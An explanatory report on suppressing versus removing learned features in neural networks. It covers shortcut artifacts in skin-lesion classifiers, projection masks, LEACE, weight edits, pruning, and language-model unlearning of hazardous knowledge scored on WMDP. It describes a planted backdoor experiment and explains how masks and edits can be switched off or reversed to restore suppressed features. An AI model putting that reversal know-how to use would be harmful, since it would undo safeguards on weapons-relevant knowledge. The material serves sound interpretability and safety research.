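# Suppressing versus removing a learned feature in neural networks

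## How a network stores and uses a learned feature

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following hand-written rules. During training it acquires features, which are properties of the input or pieces of knowledge that it can represent and use to produce an output. Developers can intervene when they don't want a feature. The feature is suppressed if it no longer shows in the output but the network still holds what it needs to bring it back easily. It is removed if it is absent by some stated criterion. A network can produce the same outputs in either case.

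Skin-cancer classifiers are a well-studied case. The public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) holds photographs of moles and other skin lesions, and many show a brightly coloured patch on the skin beside the lesion. According to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), the patches come from a study of moles in children, in which investigators placed them next to healthy lesions. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. Some papers call the patches colour calibration charts and others call them band-aids; this report uses "band-aid".

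A network trained on pictures of skin lesions can lower its training error by treating a band-aid as evidence that the lesion is harmless, and *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ordinary network does this. The band-aid is an artifact, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) warns that a melanoma photographed next to a band-aid may be classified as an ordinary mole. If the makers of such a classifier change it so that pasting a band-aid into a picture no longer shifts the diagnosis, that result does not settle whether the network still represents band-aids internally.

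Developers of language models face the same question with higher stakes. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 4,157 expert-written multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. Developers try to lower a model's accuracy on these questions without lowering its accuracy on general tests. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) treats lower accuracy as more successful forgetting, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes the score as reflecting whether the model "has truly forgotten" the material.

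The score alone does not support that interpretation. It is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct option the highest probability. A model that always picks the first option will score about 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly across the four positions, whatever knowledge it stores. A score far below 25% would even be evidence that the knowledge is still there, since a model is unlikely to avoid the correct answers consistently without some internal information that distinguishes them.

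### Weights, activations and directions

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers *a*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, adds a second set of stored numbers *b*, called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The layer's output is ReLU(*Wa* + *b*). VGG16, the image classifier that both Rieger's and Nauta's groups used, has thirteen convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by three fully connected layers, which turn the result into a diagnosis.

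Training sets the network's weights and biases (from here on, simply "weights"), and a developer saves them to disk. They stay the same from one photograph to the next. The numbers each layer outputs are called activations, and the network computes them afresh for every input. It has no activations when no photograph is passing through it, so anything it retains about band-aids between photographs is stored in its weights.

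The activations of a layer with *m* units are *m* numbers, which can be treated as a point in *m*-dimensional space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) set out the view, now common, that features of the input correspond to directions in this space. An activation vector is then a sum, *h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + …, where each *w* is the direction of one feature and each *f* is how strongly that feature is present. A photograph with a band-aid has an activation vector further along the band-aid direction than the same photograph without one. This view is a working assumption. *Toy Models of Superposition* established it for very small networks and said it was unclear what would carry over to real ones.

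A concept vector is an estimate of such a direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the usual recipe:

1. Collect photographs with band-aids and photographs without them.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's dividing surface, pointing toward the band-aid group.

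The choice of layer matters because networks tend to represent simple properties, such as colour and edges, in early layers and more abstract ones, such as the band-aid, nearer the output. The recipe also returns a vector for any two sets of pictures, even random ones. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the estimate, typically 500 times with new random counterexamples, and keep the concept only if its measured influence on the output is consistent.

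*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a subtler problem with the third step. A classifier is trained to separate the groups as well as possible, and the direction that does this best may differ from the direction in which the band-aid moves the activations. In a layer with two units, suppose a band-aid adds 1 to the first unit, and the photograph's brightness adds a varying amount *n* to both. Pictures without a band-aid are then at (*n*, *n*) and pictures with one at (1 + *n*, *n*). The best separator is the first unit minus the second, the vector (1, −1), because the subtraction cancels the brightness. But the band-aid moves activations along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away. Pahde and colleagues propose using the difference between the two group averages, which here is exactly (1, 0) if average brightness is the same in both groups.

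That proviso matters for the skin archive. If the band-aid photographs come mostly from children, the difference of averages will also partly represent young skin. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) reduce this problem by inserting the artifact into clean images, so that each pair differs only in the insertion. The inserted object may still cover part of the original image. In their synthetic bird pictures, a green box hides much of the beak, and they rely on large numbers of pairs to reduce this effect.

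To test whether the diagnosis depends on the band-aid direction, Kim and colleagues compute a second quantity, the sensitivity of a class score to a small push along the concept vector. The sensitivity is the dot product ∇*s* · *v*, where *v* is the concept vector and ∇*s* is the gradient of the class score *s* with respect to the activations. It can be zero even at a layer where the network cleanly separates band-aid pictures from others, so finding a direction for the band-aid does not show that the diagnosis depends on it.

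### Overlapping features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A layer of *m* units has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more than *m* features in that layer by letting their directions overlap. This is called superposition.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates how a network stores and reads features with five feature directions spaced evenly in two dimensions, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. A feature's reading is how far the activation extends along its direction. When that feature alone is present at strength 1, the reading is 1. When a neighbour is also present at strength 1, the reading is 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, and the extra 0.31 is interference. A network can tolerate interference when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in the same input. A ReLU helps further. Subtracting 0.31 from the reading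 before the ReLU makes a neighbour on its own read zero, but the true feature on its own then reads 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off in general terms, saying that a nonlinear reading suppresses small interference but also shrinks the real values.

Overlap between features is one reason suppressing a feature is easier than removing it. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) considers the extreme case of two features, A and B, that point in opposite directions along one axis. Deleting the axis removes both. A ReLU can silence B's output without changing A's, but B's trace stays in the activations. Milder overlaps also occur in image classifiers. Kim and colleagues note that the vectors for brown hair and black hair are far from perpendicular. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a horse classifier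 that relies on the hurdles in show-jumping photographs. Its direction for hurdles overlaps with the one for stripes, which the network needs to tell zebras from horses.

Researchers in this field often use two tools to find features. One is the probe, a small predictor trained separately to read a named feature from a network's activations, such as the linear classifier in Kim's recipe. If a probe can pick out band-aid pictures it has not seen before, the activations carry information about band-aids. Shi and colleagues place this near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature, because the network may not use that information. A probe's failure is even weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a linear probe finds only what a weighted sum can extract, and a more flexible predictor may succeed on the same activations.

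Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need someone to name the feature beforehand. It is a second, small network that researchers train to reconstruct the first network's activations from a code, a list of numbers that is many times longer than the activation and mostly zeros. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns an activation *x* into a code *c* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*₁) + *b*₂), and a decoder rebuilds *x* from *c*. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total size of the code's entries. The second penalty pushes most entries to zero, so the decoder must rebuild each activation from a few directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing, which they can then label by looking at the inputs that activate it. The resulting features are estimates that depend on how the autoencoder was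 set up. One feature of the network may be split over several entries, and an entry with a convincing label may correspond to nothing that the network uses.

### Detector, activations, reader

Bareeva and colleagues cut a network in two at a chosen layer. The part before the cut, the feature extractor, turns the photograph into activations, and the part after it, the model head, turns the activations into a diagnosis. In a simplified picture of a single feature, some weights before the cut (its detector) compute the feature from the input, the activations carry the result across, and some weights after the cut (its reader) use it to produce the output. Whether a weight belongs to a detector or a reader depends on the cut. For example, a weight in layer seven may belong to the reader of a feature from layer four and to the detector of a feature in layer ten.

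For a single unit the arithmetic is short. Let the band-aid be present in the activations with strength *s* along direction *v*, and let a later unit that gathers evidence for "benign" have weights *r* and bias *b*. The band-aid contributes *s*(*r* · *v*) to that unit's sum. An intervention can bring this contribution to zero at three places:

- In the detector, so that *s* stays at zero whatever the picture shows.
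- In the activations, by deleting the part along *v* on its way through.
- In the reader, by changing *r* until *r* · *v* is zero.

An intervention can also hide the contribution while leaving it intact. Suppose *s* is 1, *r* · *v* is 2, and nothing else feeds the unit. With a bias of 0, the unit outputs 2. With a bias of −5, the band-aid still raises the sum from −5 to −3, but the ReLU turns both values into zero. The detector and the reading weights are unchanged, so restoring the bias undoes the intervention. Samanta and colleagues built a network with this structure, using sixteen inputs, four hidden units and sixteen outputs so that they could trace every contribution. They distinguish between a small output, a recoverable readout and a weakened internal contribution.

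The skin classifier shows why it is useful to distinguish the detector from the reader. Nauta and colleagues took a VGG16 already trained on another task, froze its feature-extraction layers, and trained only the final classification layers on skin images. Anything the frozen layers do to make a band-aid's coloured ellipse stand out was therefore in place before that training began. Training on the ISIC archive produced the reader, the link from the ellipse to "benign". Whether the network still detects band-aids is thus a separate question from whether it still uses them to classify an image. One could remove the link completely without making the network any worse at detecting band-aids, and that may be enough for a dermatologist.

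In the language model, the feature is a piece of knowledge, and the detector is the set of weights that computes an internal trace of the answer from the words of a question. If an intervention breaks only the path from that trace to the choice of an option, the multiple-choice score falls to chance, but the weights that compute the hazardous answer stay in place. Detectors and readers are also harder to separate here, because a fact may have several detectors that respond to different phrasings and several readers, one for picking an option and another for writing a paragraph.

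### Operations and outcomes

Developers have three kinds of operation for suppressing or removing a learned feature. Masking changes activations or outputs while the model runs, for example by removing the component of the activations along a concept vector, and leaves the stored weights unchanged. A weight edit changes stored weights directly, by formula or by deleting units, without further training. Retraining either trains some or all of the existing network further or trains a new network from random weights.

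"Suppressed" and "removed" describe the state of a feature after an operation on the network, but the literature does not always distinguish this outcome from the operation itself. Anders and colleagues say that their projection method suppresses an artifact and does not truly unlearn it, because the weights get no chance to adapt. They infer the outcome from the kind of operation used. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) chooses between the words based on an internal test. If putting the original feature values back into the altered network restores the lost predictions, the feature was only suppressed.

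The second usage is safer because an operation does not determine its outcome. If the developer freezes the early layers during retraining, as Nauta and colleagues did, retraining cannot change any part of a detector in those layers. A weight edit may change the detector or only the part of the network that reads its output. Masking leaves the detector in the saved file, and anyone who holds the file can switch the mask off, but a user who sees only the masked outputs may have no way to access the detector. Whether the feature counts as removed then depends on whether the criterion concerns the stored weights or the outputs that such a user can obtain.

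## Masking a feature while the model runs

One well-studied mask for image classifiers is Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced in 2020. To mask band-aids, a developer needs a unit-length concept vector *v* for the band-aid at one layer and a set of photographs without band-aids.

### Deriving the projection

Let *a* be a photograph's activation vector at the chosen layer, and *z* the average activation vector of the photographs without band-aids. The developer wants to replace *a* with a vector *p* that has the same position along *v* as *z*, so *v* · *p* = *v* · *z*. Many vectors meet this condition, and the best is the one closest to *a*, because it changes the rest of the activation least.

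Moving at right angles to *v* would add distance without helping to meet the condition. The shortest correction therefore runs along *v*, and *p* = *a* − *cv* for some number *c*. Since *v* has length 1, the condition becomes *v* · *a* − *c* = *v* · *z*, which gives *c* = *v* · (*a* − *z*). The mask is

*h*(*a*) = *a* − *vv*ᵀ(*a* − *z*),

where *vv*ᵀ(*a* − *z*) is matrix notation for the vector *v* multiplied by the number *c*.

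The difference *a* − *z* is how far the photograph departs from the average clean one. Multiplying it by *v*ᵀ gives the amount of that departure in the band-aid direction, and multiplying the result by *v* gives the vector to subtract. Without *z*, the mask would set every photograph to zero along *v*, which may be far from where clean photographs lie. To mask several artifacts at once, Bareeva and colleagues make the artifacts' concept vectors the columns of a matrix *V* and subtract *V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ(*a* − *z*). The factor (*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the vectors, so the mask does not subtract a shared part twice.

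In software, the mask is an extra layer between the chosen layer and the next one. The mask needs no further training in the case Anders and colleagues designed it for, where the artifact appears in only one class. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that this is because a network that relies on the artifact still separates the classes correctly when the artifact is absent, and the mask makes every picture look as if it lacked the artifact.

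This reasoning rests on two assumptions, which Bareeva and colleagues state explicitly:

1. Adding the artifact to a picture increases its activation along *v*.
2. The network encodes everything else at right angles to *v*, so pictures without the artifact do not vary along *v* at all.

Anders and colleagues call the second assumption strong. The two-unit layer from the previous section shows what happens when it fails. In that layer, a photograph of brightness *n* has activations (*n*, *n*), and a band-aid adds 1 to the first unit, so *v* = (1, 0). Suppose the average brightness is 3. A photograph of brightness 5 then has activations (5, 5) without a band-aid and (6, 5) with one, and the mask sends both to (3, 5). This removes the effect of the band-aid, but the first unit also no longer varies with brightness. If later layers need that variation to classify the lesion, the mask will cause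 errors on photographs that never had a band-aid. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) uses the common name "collateral damage" for such harm to clean photographs.

### How far the assumptions hold

Bareeva and colleagues checked both assumptions in trained networks. For the first, they pasted artifacts into clean pictures and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting change in activations and the concept vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For band-aids in ResNet18, a common image classifier, the average similarity was 0.406 when they estimated the vector from pasted pairs and 0.166 when they estimated it from ordinary archive photographs. In VGG16, the figures were 0.588 and 0.482.

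At a similarity of 0.406, the part of the change along *v* is only about two-fifths as long as the whole change, and the mask leaves the rest in place. Some of the rest comes from what the pasted patch covers up. Even so, a single vector seems to capture the band-aid rather poorly.

The second assumption also failed. In a ResNet18 trained on skin images, clean photographs varied along the vector for light reflections. Pale skin or white patches, which may be medically relevant, gave high values.

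### Masking only under a condition

Collateral damage falls on pictures that needed no correction, so Bareeva and colleagues proposed applying the mask selectively. In their version, Reactive Class Artifact Compensation (R-ClArC), the network first processes the picture as usual. A test then decides which artifacts to mask, if any. If it selects one, the network recomputes its answer from the masked layer onward. They tried two conditions and a combination of them:

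- **Class condition.** The network's first answer is a class associated with the artifact, such as "ordinary mole" for band-aids.
- **Artifact condition.** A linear classifier, trained on the network's activations, reports that the artifact is present. For band-aids these classifiers were 95.9% accurate on held-out data in ResNet18 and 100% accurate in VGG16.
- **Combined condition.** Both of the above hold.

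In the artifact condition, a classifier triggers the mask when it detects a band-aid from the network's own activations. The method therefore works only while the network still detects the feature that the mask suppresses.

In the main experiment, from 2024, Bareeva and colleagues used computer-generated birds of two classes. They placed a green box beside a third of the class 0 birds in the training data and changed those birds' labels to class 1. Networks trained on this data learned to classify any image with the box as class 1, a planted shortcut known as a backdoor. The test set contained 100 correctly labelled birds of each class, and every test bird with a box belonged to class 0. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three network designs.

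| Network | Test images | No mask | Plain mask | Combined conditional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | With box | 12.1 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| ResNet18 | Clean | 98.8 | 40.1 | 97.6 |
| VGG16 | With box | 27.3 | 0.0 | 27.3 |
| VGG16 | Clean | 98.8 | 59.9 | 98.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | With box | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 99.4 | 91.6 | 99.4 |

For ResNet18, the plain mask scored 100% on images with the box because class 0 happened to be their true class. The network's direction for the box overlapped with its direction for class 1, so masking the box also pushed real class 1 birds into class 0. The percentages fit a test set of 33 images with the box and 167 without, where 67 of the 167 show class 0 birds. A model that always answered "class 0" would get 33 out of 33 with the box and 67 out of 167, or 40.1%, without it, which are exactly the plain mask's scores.

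The combined conditional mask did much better on this network. It corrected nearly all the images with the box and lowered accuracy on clean ones by about one percentage point.

Neither mask corrected the error in the other two networks. With the plain mask, VGG16 scored exactly as if it always answered "class 1", which is the error the mask was meant to correct. The combined mask brought its clean accuracy back to 98.8% but left accuracy on images with the box at 27.3%, the same as with no mask. EfficientNet-B0 followed the same pattern. The conditions prevented collateral damage in all three networks.

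Bareeva and colleagues also measured artifact relevance, the percentage of the network's output score attributed to the box. They calculated it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among the pixels of the input. In ResNet18 the plain mask only lowered artifact relevance from 28.6% to 17.9%, and they conclude that suppressing a single direction may not be enough to eliminate the artifact's influence. The measure is hard to interpret on its own. In VGG16 the combined mask lowered it from 22.7% to 11.3% without correcting any more answers, and the experiment didn't include a comparison with a network that never learned the box.

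On real skin photographs, Bareeva and colleagues masked band-aids, skin markers and reflections together. The plain mask lowered ResNet18's accuracy on clean photographs from 83.3% to 61.0%, while the combined mask kept it at 83.0%. Accuracy on the archive's own artifact photographs is a poor test of the correction, because the shortcut usually gives the right answer on them, so the researchers pasted a reflection onto every test photograph. VGG16 then scored 20.1% with no mask, 56.8% with the plain mask and 27.4% with the combined one. When every picture contains the artifact, a conditional mask has no clean pictures to protect, and it leaves an error uncorrected each time its condition fails to trigger.

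Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) later addressed the cause of the damage, the overlap between concept vectors, in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. They estimated the vectors for many concepts jointly and penalized any pair that was not at right angles. To test the method, they used celebrity portraits and printed a timestamp on 40% of those showing blonde people and 0.5% of the others. They often added a white box along with the timestamp so that the two concepts would become entangled. With ordinary vectors, P-ClArC helped slightly on portraits with a timestamp and did considerable harm on clean ones. With the new vectors, it performed well on both.

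This is encouraging for P-ClArC, but the method needs labelled examples of every concept it should protect, and the test used a single network with an artificial artifact. R-ClArC, the conditional version, has had less follow-up. Delzer and Bender included P-ClArC when they compared correction methods but left out R-ClArC because it was too recent.

### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which, unlike P-ClArC, offers a guarantee about what remains in the activations. On the data used to fit the mask, no linear predictor that reads the concept from the masked layer can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss. A linear predictor is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and a constant predictor gives the same output whatever the activations are. The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions,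 and it is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Researchers normally use convex losses to train linear classifiers.

*LEACE* proves that this guarantee holds exactly when the average activation is the same for inputs with and without the concept. Equal averages are enough because some constant predictor then does at least as well as any given linear predictor. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average activation. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss on the group is at least the loss of that average output. If both groups have the same average activation, this output is the same for both, so a constant predictor that always gives it does at least as well.

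A P-ClArC mask also meets this condition if *v* is exactly the difference between the two group averages on the fitting data. The advantage of LEACE is that it changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, among all linear maps (with a constant shift) that equalise the averages. It first rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and no two are correlated. It then projects out the part that correlates with the concept and undoes the rescaling.

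In the two-unit example, suppose half the photographs at each brightness have band-aids. P-ClArC sends both (5, 5) and (6, 5) to (3, 5), while LEACE sends both to (5.5, 5). Because brightness affects both units, LEACE can use the second unit to restore the brightness in the first, and the result is still the same with or without a band-aid.

The guarantee has three important gaps. First, it doesn't cover nonlinear predictors. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 in every clean photograph, and either 1 or −1, equally often, in photographs with a band-aid. Both groups average 0, so the guarantee holds, but the activation's absolute value still identifies every photograph with a band-aid. Two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value, so the layers after the mask could do it. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking all nonlinear predictors without destroying other information is intractable in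 general.

The second gap is that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit LEACE, not new data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both gaps on celebrity portraits, using four image networks and 85 pairs of attributes. The score was the probability that a predictor ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so guessing gives 0.5. After LEACE, a linear predictor scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear predictors averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 depending on the network, and small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. The linear guarantee nearly held on new faces, but nonlinear predictors could still recover most of the information.

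The third gap appears when the unwanted feature is associated with the task. A study by He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the unwanted feature was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat one. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Any useful score for collapsed lungs will therefore be higher on average for images with tubes. LEACE makes the two averages equal, so a linear score that still detects collapsed lungs must offset this difference, for example by giving images with tubes lower values than other images with the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use those differences to infer whether a tube is present.

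A predictor given the diagnosis scored 0.870 at detecting tubes before LEACE and still scored 0.771 afterwards. The score of a linear predictor for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. He and colleagues then changed the target, equalising the averages within each diagnosis separately. The linear predictor's score for collapsed lungs recovered to 0.865, while the score for detecting tubes was 0.767, about the same as under ordinary LEACE. A nonlinear predictor for collapsed lungs lost little in either case, so LEACE mainly lowered the scores of linear predictors.

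A similar effect may explain a result in *LEACE*, which erased gender from the last layer of BERT, a language model, and then used that layer to predict people's professions from short biographies. The gap between women and men in the share of each profession's members identified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased activations raised the gap to 0.158. After erasure, women and men had the same average activation overall, but the refitted classifier still found differences between them within professions.

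### Masks on language models

In a deep network, erasing a concept at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can turn nonlinear traces of it back into linear ones. *LEACE* therefore also describes concept scrubbing, which fits a mask to the first layer, passes the masked activations to the second, fits a new mask there, and continues this way through the last layer.

The test erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from several language models. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied on part-of-speech information. The test doesn't show whether scrubbing can erase something much narrower, such as the hazardous knowledge behind the WMDP questions, and *LEACE* lists narrower concepts as future work.

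Steering is a simpler kind of mask. As the model generates text, added code shifts its activations along a concept vector or deletes their component along it. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a concept this way is a special case of LEACE in which the activations average zero, have equal variance in every direction and are uncorrelated. When units are correlated, as in the brightness example, plain deletion differs from LEACE and changes the activations more than it needs to.

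Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, survey other ways to make a language model behave as if it had lost its forget set, the data or knowledge that the developer wants gone. Several leave the original weights alone:

- A sparse autoencoder identifies features related to the forget set in the activations, and added code negates them.
- A small add-on module changes the activations while the original model stays frozen.
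- A second model, trained to isolate the influence of the forget set, supplies scores that are subtracted from the main model's scores for each possible next word.
- A retrieval system compares the output with the forget set and blocks words that match.

Ren and colleagues class all of these as suppression because the model may still encode the material. Some related methods change the prompt instead, for example by adding an instruction to keep certain facts confidential.

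### Where a mask protects

Masking leaves the saved weights unchanged, so switching the mask off restores the original behaviour exactly, with no training or data. A hospital that runs the skin classifier on its own server can keep the mask on for every photograph, and a company that offers a language model only through its website can do the same for every conversation. If either one publishes the weights, other people can run the model without the mask. A developer can sometimes make a P-ClArC mask harder to switch off by folding it into the weights of the next layer, but this edits the weights rather than masking the feature while the model runs.

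Even while it is running, a mask affects only the layers after it. The earlier layers still compute the band-aid feature, and a probe trained on their activations could still find it. Delzer and Bender warn that fine-tuning the layers before the mask can also defeat it, because the network may learn to represent the artifact along a new direction that the old concept vector no longer matches.

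## Editing the weights

A developer can often write a P-ClArC mask into the weights of the next layer. Suppose that layer computes *Wa* + *b*. The mask feeds it *h*(*a*) = *a* − *vv*ᵀ(*a* − *z*) instead of *a*, and multiplying out gives

*W h*(*a*) + *b* = *W*(*I* − *vv*ᵀ)*a* + (*b* + *Wvv*ᵀ*z*).

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The right-hand side is a fixed matrix times *a* plus a fixed vector, the same form as the original layer. The developer can therefore delete the mask and store new weights and biases instead:

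*W*′ = *W*(*I* − *vv*ᵀ) and *b*′ = *b* + *Wvv*ᵀ*z*.

Take a layer with two inputs and one output, where *v* = (0.6, 0.8), *a* = (2, 1), *z* = (1, 0), *W* = (1, 2) and *b* = 0.

- **No intervention.** The output is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4.
- **Mask.** The difference *a* − *z* is (1, 1), which extends 1.4 along *v*. Subtracting 1.4*v* from *a* gives *h*(*a*) = (1.16, −0.12), and the output is 1.16 − 0.24 = 0.92.
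- **Edit.** Since *Wv* = 2.2, the new weights are *W*′ = (1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24). The new bias is *b*′ = 2.2 × 0.6 = 1.32. The output is −0.64 + 0.24 + 1.32 = 0.92.

The two models give the same output for every *a*, apart from rounding errors. A test of outputs alone therefore can't show that the band-aid is suppressed in one model and removed from the other.

### What the edit erases

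The models do differ inside. The masked model still stores *Wv* = 2.2, the strength of the unit's response to the band-aid. The edited model has no switch, and its *W*′*v* is 0. The old value cannot be recovered from *W*′ alone, because original weights of (0.4, 1.2), with a response of only 1.2, would also have become (−0.32, 0.24) after the edit. The edit erases one such number for each output unit. In the second fully connected layer of VGG16, which has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that is 4,096 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million weights.

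The new bias can reveal the erased number. If the original bias was 0, anyone who knows *v* and *z* can recover 2.2 by dividing 1.32 by *v* · *z* = 0.6. This could happen in practice, because modern language models often have no bias terms, as Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) note in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. A bias in only one layer of such a model would stand out.

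As with the mask, the earlier layers still detect the band-aid, and *a* still has a component of 2 along *v*. Restoring the shortcut requires the direction *v* and one number per output unit. Adding 2.2*v* to *W*′ and setting the bias back to 0 restores the original weights, (1, 2), and bias.

### Where the mask and the edit diverge

The derivation assumes that *W* is the only route from *a* to the output. Many networks, including ResNet18, also have skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers and add them back in later. Suppose a skip connection adds the first entry of *a* to the unit's output. A mask placed before the split changes both routes and gives 0.92 + 1.16 = 2.08, while editing *W* changes only the route through *W* and gives 0.92 + 2 = 2.92. The difference of 0.84 is the part of the band-aid signal that still reaches the output through the skip connection.

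A ReLU between the mask and *W* also makes the masked and edited models give different outputs. It turns (1.16, −0.12) into (1.16, 0), so the masked model outputs 1.16 while the edited one still outputs 0.92. Conditional masks such as R-ClArC can't be folded into *W*, because a fixed matrix applies the same transformation to every photograph.

Transformers, the design behind most language models and some image classifiers, depend heavily on skip connections. Each layer reads from a shared running total, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. A typical layer contains attention heads, which move information between words or image patches, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) states that masking a single component's output and editing its output weights give identical values everywhere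 in the network.

Predicting the effect of several edits at once is harder. A common shortcut is to mask each component separately, hold the other components' activations at their recorded values, and combine the effects. But if a developer edits both an attention head and the MLP after it, the MLP receives a different input from the one in the recording. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) measures this error as the gap between the prediction and the output of a network with edited weights. A developer can avoid the error by running the edited network.

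### Reader, carried direction or detector

The edit to *W* changes how one part of the network uses the feature, but leaves the feature in the activations, where other parts can still use it. Such an edit can be very small. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) proposes a technique that weakens a feature's contribution to the prediction by any chosen amount. The technique aims to retain what the model originally learned, so it is designed to suppress the feature rather than remove it.

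A developer can instead keep the feature out of the activations by editing the layer that writes them. If that layer writes *W*ₒᵤₜ*x*, where *x* is the activity of its internal units, the edit replaces *W*ₒᵤₜ with *W*ₒᵤₜ − *vv*ᵀ*W*ₒᵤₜ. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) derives this formula for the residual stream. The layer then can't write anything along *v*, but its internal units still respond to the feature. Any other component that writes along *v* needs the same edit.

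In a network like VGG16, a ReLU follows each of these layers and can undo part of the edit. Suppose the edit moves a photograph to (1.16, −0.12), so that its position along *v* is 0.6, the clean average. The ReLU then sets the negative coordinate to zero, which moves the photograph to (1.16, 0) and its position along *v* to 0.696. Because the ReLU changes some photographs and not others, positions along *v* vary again and may carry information about band-aids.

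Only a change to the detector can stop the network from registering the band-aid at all. This is also the hardest edit to make, because the detector combines colour and edge features that the network needs for recognising lesions. The developer has to disrupt how the detector combines these features without changing the features themselves.

### Deleting units

Pruning a unit deletes its incoming and outgoing weights. This works well if one unit detects the artifact and does nothing else. Suppose instead that a band-aid adds 0.9 to one unit and 0.3 to another, and a later unit sums the two, so the band-aid contributes 1.2. Deleting the first unit lowers this to 0.3. If the later unit's ReLU needs a total above 0.5 to produce any output, the remaining 0.3 has no visible effect on its own.

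The deletion removed three-quarters of the contribution but did not remove the information. The second unit still identifies every band-aid photograph, provided that nothing else changes its activation much, and multiplying its outgoing weight by four restores the full contribution of 1.2.

In 2023, Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, applied a gentler form of pruning to artifacts that the developer has not found. A Clever Hans strategy is a shortcut that gives right answers for the wrong reason, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's body language. In their scenario, a user downloads a classifier and has only clean images to check it with, so no explanation of its decisions will reveal the artifact. Their method weakens whatever the clean images rarely activate. It multiplies each unit's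 activation by

*c* = *m*/(*m* + *λ*),

where *m* is the unit's mean squared activation on the clean images and *λ* sets the strength. With *λ* = 0.1, a unit with *m* = 4 keeps 98% of its activation and a unit with *m* = 0.01 keeps 9%.

Linhardt and colleagues point out that the developer can either multiply the outgoing weights by *c* or leave the weights intact and insert a layer that does the scaling. The same pruning can therefore be an edit or a mask. The edit is reversible unless *c* is zero, because dividing the edited weights by *c* restores the originals.

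A unit that responds to both lesions and band-aids stays active on clean images, so this method does not prune it. Linhardt and colleagues therefore built a second version, PCA-EGEM, which weakens combinations of units instead. It finds the directions in which clean activations vary most, keeps those, and shrinks the rest.

One test of both versions used a VGG16 trained on the ISIC archive and up to 700 clean images per diagnosis. When a coloured patch was pasted onto every test image, no method fully removed its effect. PCA-EGEM preserved accuracy on clean images and was the only method to raise accuracy on patched images by more than ten percentage points. Retraining the whole network on the clean images left accuracy on patched images almost unchanged.

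Pruning did better on handwritten digits, where the artifact was a three-pixel mark in the corner of the eights. The original network lost about 30% of its accuracy when every digit had the mark, and pruning recovered almost all of that loss. Linhardt and colleagues suspect that some layer of this simple network kept the mark nearly separate from everything else. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the network still detects the mark.

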